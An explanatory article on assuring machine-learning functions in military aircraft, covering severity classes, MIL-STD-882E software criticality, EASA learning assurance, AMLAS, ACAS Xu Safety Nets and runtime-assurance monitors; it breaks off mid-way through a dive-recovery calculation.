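# Verification and validation of machine learning in safety-critical defence systems: development assurance and runtime monitoring

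## What it takes to trust a learned function in a military system

Armed forces are putting learned functions into aircraft, vehicles, weapons and planning systems. A learned function is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that picks out trucks in camera images and a large language model that drafts orders. Errors in some of these functions can kill, so before a commander relies on one, somebody has to judge it safe enough and justify that judgement. Engineers call this work assurance. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes it as gathering evidence, often from several parties, and arranging it in a logical argument called the assurance case. Decision makers learn from the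 argument how much confidence they can place in the system, though it does not give them a guarantee.

The example from here on is an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft with three learned functions. A small neural network uses the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft to avoid collisions by commanding a turn, climb or descent. A camera-based detector marks possible targets on the ground. A language model drafts mission plans covering routes, timings and fuel, which staff officers review before take-off.

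The collision-avoidance network endangers people when it fails to command a manoeuvre in front of an airliner or commands a needless one into other traffic, and either error leaves only seconds to correct it. The detector can mark a school bus as a missile launcher, which may lead someone to fire on the bus, or it can miss a real launcher. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from ministries, industry and universities, describes a scenario in which an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, and a fighter aircraft's detector no longer finds them because it has learned to treat vegetation as background. The main danger with the language model is a plan that reads well but is wrong, with, for example, a route through a civil air corridor or a fuel figure that leaves no margin for the return. Staff may have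 hours to notice the error, but they may see little reason to check a fluent draft closely.

### The basic terms

Verification means checking a system against its specification. Validation means checking it against what its users need. Dstl puts the pair as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the specification for the detector is that it must find 95% of military trucks in daylight images taken below 3,000 metres. Engineers verify it by running it on images it has never seen and counting. If the enemy moves its trucks at night, the detector can pass that check and still be useless, and a validation exercise with the squadron that will fly it ought to bring this out. (Machine-learning practitioners use the word in another sense: their "validation set" is data they hold back during development to compare candidate models.)

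Both activities depend on clear requirements, which learned functions often lack. Dstl explains that in conventional engineering, designers break a broad intention down into precise, testable statements, and a pass on each one counts towards the whole. For a learned function, the training data serves as part of the specification. Labelled pictures may give examples of trucks, but no document defines how similar to them an object must be to count as a truck. Engineers also cannot test the model on its own. The European Defence Agency treats the model and the data processing before and after it as one unit, because they are too closely linked to verify separately.

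The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions under which designers intend a function to work. For the detector, these might be daylight, temperate farmland and a height between 500 and 3,000 metres. An input can fall inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, a snow-covered field in daylight is inside that ODD, but the developers may have no pictures of one. Civil regulators can keep an airliner's ODD nearly constant because they fix the routes and procedures. The European Defence Agency points out that a military ODD shifts because an adversary works to change the conditions.

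Development assurance is the work done before fielding. The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, defines it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. For the collision-avoidance network, a reviewer might notice that the requirements omit encounters with two aircraft at once, have the team add them, and then check that the training and test data include such encounters. Engineers have adapted this approach to learned functions and call it learning assurance, which has its own lifecycle for data and training.

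Runtime assurance consists of mechanisms that watch the system while it is in use and take predefined action when something goes wrong. On the example aircraft, a monitor could check each manoeuvre the network commands against a minimum safe height. If the manoeuvre would take the aircraft too low, the monitor rejects it and hands control to a backup function, a few hand-written rules that level the wings and climb to a holding pattern. The holding pattern is the safe state, where the aircraft can stay for a while without causing the hazard. For the language model, the equivalent might be a filter that blocks any draft plan with a waypoint in forbidden airspace. Filters and permission limits of this kind around a large model are called guardrails.

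### How consequences set the rigour

Assurance costs money, so safety engineers decide how much to apply by considering what a failure would do. A cabin light gets less than a flight control. In civil aviation, engineers list failure conditions and sort them by severity. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people, and to which one or more failures or errors contribute. The table gives the severity classes and probability limits that the FAA uses for large transport aeroplanes, and the development assurance levels, A to E, that civil industry guidelines attach to each class.

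| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
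| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹, one event in a billion flight hours, from the historical accident record. The older European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* puts that record at roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Regulators attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, an assumption the International Federation of Airworthiness repeats. Dividing 10⁻⁷ among those conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure therefore depends on round-number assumptions, and the FAA treats its probability values as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement.

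The probability and the letter deal with different causes of failure. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit will break, because parts fail at measurable rates. A design mistake is present in every copy from the first day. For simple systems, developers have traditionally found such mistakes through exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex ones, the FAA explains, exhaustive testing is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers use development assurance instead, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the consequences. A manufacturer with level A software therefore shows that its developers did the work level A requires, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), applicants propose and justify a level for each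 function and for each item that implements it.

The rules also require that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If two detectors learned from the same images and both miss camouflaged objects, their failures would count as one. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two supposedly separate protections.

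All of this concerns large aeroplanes with people on board. An uncrewed aircraft has no occupants, so its severity classes have to be based on harm to people on the ground and in nearby aircraft, and the civil numbers do not apply unchanged.

### The American military standard

Military programmes in the United States use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition is an amendment, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A Joint System Safety Standards Working Group is responsible for updating the requirements, and its options include revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government standard.

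Under the 2012 text, a safety team places each possible mishap in one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss between $1 million and $10 million. The two lower categories are marginal and negligible. One death is enough for the top category, whereas the FAA refers to multiple fatalities, meaning two or more. A crash that hurts nobody is also catastrophic if it destroys an aircraft worth at least $10 million, as a combat aircraft may well be.

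The team then estimates likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable, generally less than one in a million), with F for hazards that the designers have eliminated. These letters are unrelated to the civil assurance levels. A matrix combines severity and likelihood into a risk level. A catastrophic mishap is a High risk if its likelihood is occasional, Serious if remote, and still Medium if improbable. The Department of Defense also ranks the remedies. Designing the hazard out comes first. Warning signs, training and procedures, such as a rule that staff officers must read every draft plan, come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone against catastrophic or critical hazards.

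The method is different for software because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from past data. The Department of Defense instead replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has. Severity and degree of control together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with the most work required at level 1.

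| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no predetermined way to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: several independent protections for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
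| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 removes the code analysis, and index 3 also removes the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

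The collision-avoidance network has index 1 because it has direct control and its errors can kill. Adding an independent monitor with time to intervene would move it down a row but not change its index, since the top two rows have the same value for catastrophic mishaps. The detector's index depends on how its output is used. It is 1 if a weapon can be released without a person's consent, and 2 if an operator has to confirm the target and several independent checks protect against each kind of mistake. On a strict reading, the language model that drafts plans belongs above the "influential" row, which would give it index 3, even though it only informs people. That row is for software whose users need not act to prevent a mishap, and a reviewer would have to catch a fatal mistake in a draft plan.

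The code analysis required at Index 1 is also poorly suited to neural networks. It made sense when programmers wrote the behaviour into the code. A neural network's code is short and much the same from one network to the next, while its behaviour comes from the trained weights, which number from thousands to many billions. An inspector could read every weight and still not know what the network will do over a snowfield.

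### Safety-critical and mission-critical

In MIL-STD-882E, safety-critical describes anything whose mishap would be catastrophic or critical. An item is mission-critical if its failure could prevent the force from accomplishing the mission or deprive it of an important capability. The European Defence Agency attributes both definitions to the standard, although the 2012 text's list of definitions does not include mission-critical.

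The agency uses aircraft survivability to distinguish mission-critical features from safety features. Stealth shaping, armour, flares and jammers, which help an aircraft survive enemy fire, are mission-critical. A switch that stops a missile from firing by accident on the ground is a safety feature. Safety engineers deal with accidental hazards, while survivability concerns hazards that an enemy creates on purpose. On this view, survivability does not contribute to the aircraft's safety, even though enemy fire can kill a crew just as an accident can.

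A target detector is both mission-critical and safety-critical. Missing a camouflaged battery is a mission-critical failure, because an enemy deliberately caused it and it results in a lost aircraft or a failed strike. When the same network marks a bus as a launcher, the result is an unintended death, which MIL-STD-882E counts as a mishap, so the function is also safety-critical. Developers cannot treat the two errors separately, because lowering the detector's threshold to miss fewer batteries will generally make it mark more buses as launchers.

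### Where the disagreement lies

Engineers largely share this vocabulary but disagree about which evidence should count most. Advocates of development assurance hold that developers must justify a function able to kill before it flies, with evidence about its data, its training and its behaviour across the ODD, because a monitor protects only against failures its designers anticipated. Advocates of runtime assurance answer that nobody can check a large network against every input it may meet, so it is wiser to limit what the network can do and keep a simpler system ready to take over. The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift the balance toward runtime assurance. Others would rely on tests and field performance, arguing that neither a well-documented process nor a well-designed architecture shows whether a system works against a live enemy. Much depends on the function. The collision-avoidance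 network is small and its task is easy to state, but a monitor has only seconds to act. The mission planner allows more time, but a correct plan is hard to define, and without a definition testers and monitors have little to check against.

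## The case for assuring the learned function during development

Developers choose a neural network's requirements, training data, learning method and hardware, even though they don't write its behaviour line by line. The main argument for development assurance is that a mistake in any of these choices is an engineering error, which a team can look for before the aircraft flies. Three groups have worked out this argument in detail. EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, publishes guidance for applicants. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and SAE International (G-34), has been drafting a standard since 2019. Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety argument alongside the model.

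EASA calls the goal learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which extends development assurance to errors in "a data-driven learning process". The finished function must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs that were not in its training data, and cope with difficult conditions.

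### Where the software standard stops working

Developers of civil airborne software follow the DO-178C standard. They break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can code them, and they record which code implements each requirement. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Testers then run tests based on the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. If a branch never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not exist.

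Neither check works on a neural network. If the collision-avoidance network must never command a turn towards an aircraft within 500 metres, a reviewer can't link that requirement to specific weights, because nobody can identify which ones hold the rule. Coverage fails because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100%. A hand-written detector with a special branch for night images would show a coverage gap if nobody tested it at night, but a network can reach full coverage without ever processing an image of a truck at night.

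The joint committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to find out why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, the committee keeps the existing standards for aircraft systems and for ordinary hardware and software, and adds a new process only for the learned part. It calls this part the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and their data processing.

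### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs back up through tests, each checking the level opposite it. In 2020 EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W, which joins two Vs. The learning V ends with a trained and verified model, and the implementation V ends with that model running correctly on the aircraft's computer. The committee's draft follows the same shape, and *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) applies it to a hypothetical military function. A tanker refuels fighters in flight through a boom, and a network finds the approaching fighter in the tanker's camera images.

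The work starts with requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). In the refuelling example, the safety assessment assigns the network level D, provided its errors have no worse than a minor effect. The system requirements call for it to detect F-15s and F-16s in clear and cloudy skies, over sea and desert. The team then refines these requirements until they can guide data collection, so "clear and cloudy" becomes sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. It also adds robustness requirements, such as that the network must still work when the boom hides part of the fighter. The evidence from this step is a documented set of requirements that trace to the system's needs, with an ODD precise enough to collect data against. Before anyone gathers images, a reviewer should check for overlooked conditions, for example by asking why the list omits forest and night.

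Setting the required performance is harder. The joint committee writes that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which means somebody has to choose the thresholds. Aviation engineers give failure probabilities to hardware and not to software, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require them for learned components. A network that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same input every time, so its errors are systematic. The inputs, however, turn up with some frequency, and this makes a probability meaningful:

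P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The network's failure probability is the sum of P(x)1(x) over all possible inputs x, where P(x) is how often x occurs in use and 1(x) is 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The result holds only while inputs occur with the frequencies that the developers assumed. An enemy can therefore change the failure probability by altering the scene, without touching the network.

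Pai derives a target for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure condition, with a permitted rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, leaves a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the network misses. An average flight meets two signs, so the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The network processes each image separately, and a later step confirms a sign when enough images in a run of twelve contain a detection. If six were enough and misses in successive images were independent, the network could miss about 12% of images and still meet the target. Misses probably are not independent, because fog that hides a sign in one image is still there in the next, so the developers would need a stricter figure and a justification for it.

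In the next step, data management, the team turns the ODD into requirements for the images. In the refuelling example, each lighting condition accounts for a quarter of the images, and 30% of all images show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both types and 10% no receiver aircraft. Real flight-test images do not cover the whole ODD, so the team adds synthetic ones from a simulator and sets requirements for how realistic the simulated aircraft must look. Each image may go into only one dataset, since a network tested on its own training images would appear to perform better than it does. EASA's objectives also require applicants to check the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, and to keep records that trace a delivered model back to the raw data.

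These checks are meant to find missing conditions, wrong labels and accidental patterns. The refuelling example may contain such an error, because de Cacqueray and colleagues sort images into the four lighting conditions by average brightness. Brightness might separate sun from cloud, but it would probably not separate a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon. A reviewer can question this rule because the team had to write it down.

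The evidence for training consists mostly of choices and records. Developers specify the model's inputs and outputs, select an architecture, and choose a loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A poor choice can produce a network that does well on average but badly on the rare cases that matter for safety. Developers must also identify the software and hardware used for training. EASA prefers them to rely on this environment as little as possible, and if they claim credit for it, they must qualify the tools. Most of the proof must then come from the finished model, which developers freeze before fielding.

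Most of the argument depends on verifying the trained model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) lists what EASA asks for. The applicant measures performance on test data and checks the model's behaviour against its requirements. Stability tests, which check whether small changes in the input upset the output, must cover ordinary and extreme cases across the whole ODD. Robustness tests add adverse conditions and out-of-distribution inputs. To show that the work is complete, the applicant covers every pair of ODD parameters, because a network may handle each condition separately but fail on a combination. For the refuelling network, this would include cloudy afternoons over both desert and sea.

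EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. This guards against a network that has memorised that data. It is the hardest objective to meet, and EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose for large networks unless developers have unreasonable amounts of data.

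Running the trained model on the aircraft's computer can then change its answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different total. A signed 8-bit integer goes no higher than 127, so adding 1 to 127 overflows. Under the draft standard, engineers first write an unambiguous description of the trained model, leaving out anything that concerns only training, and implement the model from that. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) gives a method for calculating how far the implemented copy may differ from the trained model. For the simplest measure, let R be the largest error that the requirements allow and E the trained model's largest error on the test data. The copy may differ from the trained model by up to R − E, because at worst the two errors add up. If the limit is 5 metres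 and the trained model's largest error is 4.2 metres, the copy may differ by up to 0.8 metres. The paper's trials on industrial examples found that the copies could keep the verified properties even with less precise numbers.

Applicants do a final round of verification on the target hardware. They can repeat all the earlier tests there, or use a comparison like the one above to show that the earlier results still hold. They also test the integrated component against its requirements, which should catch conversion faults and errors in the processing around the model. The approval does not carry over automatically if the manufacturer later changes the processor. The manufacturer must analyse the change and decide which objectives to assess again.

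### Rules still in draft

EASA has set out its objectives in concept papers, which are guidance and not law, and it applies these objectives to early projects through special conditions. It sorts applications by how much they leave to the human. Level 1 covers assistance, level 2 teaming between people and AI, and level 3 advanced automation. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. People must be able to understand the outputs as far as their task requires, and the system must record data for monitoring and accident investigation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA currently accepts only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and that it excludes components with items at assurance level A or B. EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper. This issue adds level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and reinforcement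 learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

EASA published its first proposal for formal AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular aviation domains. These proposals do not bind European air forces, because military aircraft fall outside EASA's legislation and each state regulates its own. However, de Cacqueray and colleagues describe adapting civil standards as common practice.

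The joint committee's standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, is late. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service, and only up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. The omission of security matters more to an air force than to an airline, because an enemy has reason to tamper with training data.

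### The AMLAS safety case

The York researchers organise the same kind of evidence around an argument. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that "safety is inherently context-sensitive", so an accuracy figure alone does not show whether a component is safe. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages that run in parallel with development. At each stage, the team completes part of a standard argument template, and these parts together form the component's safety case.

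Their example is a car that must obey stop signs. Stage 1, scoping, sets the requirements for the car's detector. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. It may report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Stage 2 turns these requirements into a target that a machine-learning engineer can measure, in this case a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and the network must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting and damage to the sign.

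Stage 3 covers the data, which should be accurate, balanced, complete and relevant to the operating environment. Stage 4 covers training, stage 5 covers verification on inputs outside the training data, and stage 6 covers deployment in the real system. Teams can return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses signs in fog, the team may revise the robustness requirement and collect more foggy images.

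Errors can easily go unnoticed in the step from stage 1 to stage 2. A score of 0.90 does not obviously guarantee detection in 95% of nearby frames. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a model with the chosen score also meets the three original needs, and anyone who reads the safety case can check whether they have done so. AMLAS is designed mainly for conventional networks such as image classifiers rather than large language models, so it offers little direct help with the mission planner.

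### Collision avoidance, where the specification is complete

The example aircraft's collision-avoidance network has a real counterpart in ACAS X, a family of systems that should replace the system in use today. ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its logic comes from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Solving the model produces a table that scores every possible advisory in every listed situation, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Christensen and colleagues put the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily thinned table for horizontal manoeuvres would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest version of one common flight computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

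The table gives verifiers the right answer for every listed situation, which they rarely have for a learned function. The networks are also small enough for mathematical proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver designed for such proofs. An engineer states a property, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The solver searches for an input that breaks the property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the stated region, including at points that no one tested. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties, from a set of ten, for early ACAS Xu networks. Such proofs are stronger than tests, but they cover selected properties and do not show that a network agrees with the table everywhere. The computing effort also grows exponentially with the size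 of the network.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tried to get full agreement between each network and its table by using a design called a Safety Net. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical manoeuvres. An HCAS network receives the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft and chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The researchers trained each network on its entire table to make it memorise the contents. They then ran it on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever its answer differed from the table. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network.

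| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point by construction. A less accurate network only needs a longer list of corrections, so the researchers argue that the design meets EASA's verification objectives whichever network they choose. The generalisation bound, which is hard to obtain elsewhere, is exactly zero on the grid. The system is also fast enough, since each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

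The memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for the much larger ACAS Xu table. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte of advice for each would take roughly 2 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. The same calculation for VCAS gives about 35 MiB. Any real saving would have to come from the full-scale ACAS Xu, for which the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion situations per part. They present their work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

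The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS lists bearings 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft at 4 degrees gets the advice for 0 degrees and an aircraft at 5 degrees gets the advice for 9. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, whereas the Safety Net rounds to one of them. Nobody has proved that the rounded advice is right for the aircraft's actual position. For an earlier Safety Net, Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) did cover the space between points by dividing it into 304,000 boxes and using formal verification to check for agreement throughout each box. However, they fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value for the time to closest approach.

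Few military functions offer conditions this good. The collision-avoidance networks take three or four numbers with known limits, and a complete table defines the correct output. A single high-definition frame for the target detector contains more than six million values, and no table lists which of the possible frames show a truck. Even for collision avoidance, a perfect match with the table only verifies the network. Validation also depends on whether the encounters the table's designers modelled represent those the aircraft will face. Christensen and colleagues assume controlled European airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position, and HCAS fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second. A combat aircraft will meet others that fly faster and do not broadcast their position.

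### Evidence up to level C

So far the successes have been at the lower assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues find that researchers have fitted selected learned functions, including a runway-sign classifier, into conventional processes up to level C. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. The FAA has worked project by project instead of writing general guidance first, and it has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a level D function. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, both sides could learn with little risk what evidence to ask for.

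The ceiling at level C reflects caution more than failed attempts to assure functions at higher levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's exclusion of levels A and B to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and expect the agency to revisit it as the techniques improve. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise describe the limit in their draft as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Still, the limit excludes the functions for which a military user most needs assurance. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory can be catastrophic, so the imaginary aircraft's network would probably fall above the ceiling, even though it is the easiest of the three learned functions to verify. Errors by a target detector that can trigger a weapon release can be just as severe, and its developers have no table to check it against.

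## The case for bounding the learned function at run time

Advocates of runtime assurance would keep the learned function at or below the level C ceiling and put the most rigorous work into a simpler mechanism. If this mechanism can always step in before the hazard occurs, they argue, an error in the learned function may spoil the mission but cannot cause the accident. The developers then have to prove that the mechanism works, which is a much smaller job than proving that the network does.

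### From Simplex to a standard

Engineers first made this argument about ordinary software that had grown too complex to verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Sha's Simplex architecture as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha also examined whether developers should instead build several different versions of a program. According to Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing effort among versions can raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions matters more.

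*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose developers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small piece of verified code lets it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks the order in a single pass. If the fast program exceeds a time limit or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

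A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular turn was correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still take over from that state, the system accepts the command, even if it is poor.

Sha gives two examples from aviation. The Boeing 777 has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one, based on control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. In the second example, a flight guidance system steers an autopilot. The guidance system is too complex to certify above level C, but the autopilot is certified to level A, as the whole flight control system must be. Supporters of runtime assurance want the same arrangement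 for learned functions, with a level C network giving commands inside a level A system.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, including Kerianne Hobbs, have developed the idea further. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the protective mechanism does not depend on what is inside the main controller. Verifying the mechanism gets no harder as the network grows, and developers do not have to repeat the verification when they retrain the network. Under learning assurance, by contrast, they have to revisit part of the evidence after every retraining.

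ASTM, a standards body, has turned the approach into a practice standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. It offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for complex or unassured functions, including off-the-shelf products not developed to aerospace standards. ASTM still requires the protective components to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment.

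Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of the "complex functions" that the standard covers, although neither edition's title mentions machine learning. The company accepts that such a component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

### When to switch

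The design needs a learned controller, a monitor, a backup function and a switch that sends either the controller's command or the backup's to the control surfaces. On the imaginary aircraft, the collision-avoidance network might command a steep descent to pass beneath an airliner, and the monitor must check whether the aircraft is high enough above the ground for that descent.

The monitor has to distinguish two sets of states, where a state x includes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. The safe set S contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment:

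S = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}

Here φ(x) is the margin by which a state satisfies the rule, for example the height above the terrain minus a minimum clearance. The recoverable set R is the smaller set of states in S from which the backup function, if it took over at once, would keep the aircraft in S from then on. Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and R the safe set. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in S because it has not hit anything, but it is outside R because braking cannot stop it in time.

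The switch must therefore act while the aircraft is still in R. In one version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor repeats these steps many times during a flight:

1. Predict the state that the network's command would produce by the next check.
2. Simulate the backup function from that state for a fixed time.
3. Check that the simulated path stays in S and ends in a state that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a circular holding pattern clear of terrain.
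4. Pass the network's command if both conditions hold, and otherwise switch to the backup.

The aircraft starts in R, and the monitor passes a command only if the aircraft will still be in R at the next check, so whenever the monitor rejects a command, the aircraft is in a state from which the backup can recover. This proof assumes nothing about the network, which could be badly trained or produce random answers. It does depend on the final state in step 3, because a simulation of a few seconds can't show that the aircraft will be safe for the rest of the flight unless it ends in a state where the aircraft can stay.

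Real systems also react late, because the monitor catches a dangerous command only at its next check, its sensor readings are slightly old, and the control surfaces take time to move. The simulation should therefore start from the state the aircraft could reach after one monitoring period plus the sensor and control-surface delays.

For simple systems, engineers can calculate R in advance and store it, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. This becomes impractical for vehicles with many variables, so the monitor has to simulate the recovery during flight instead. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the vehicle model.

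Designers must also choose when the monitor returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is recoverable, the network may immediately cause the same danger again, and control may switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which can wear out the actuators. Alternatively, the backup can keep control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as having a flight path clear of the ground.

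### A dive recovery in numbers

Suppose the imaginary aircraft is flying at 250 m/s with its nose 30 degrees down, over flat ground. It loses 250 × sin 30° = 125 m of height each second. Suppose also that 1.1 seconds pass before the pull-up takes full effect. This could consist of 0.1 seconds for one monitoring period, 0.2 for sensing and computing, and 0.8 for levelling the wings and building up the pull. In that time the aircraft loses

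125 m/s × 1.1 s ≈ 140 m.

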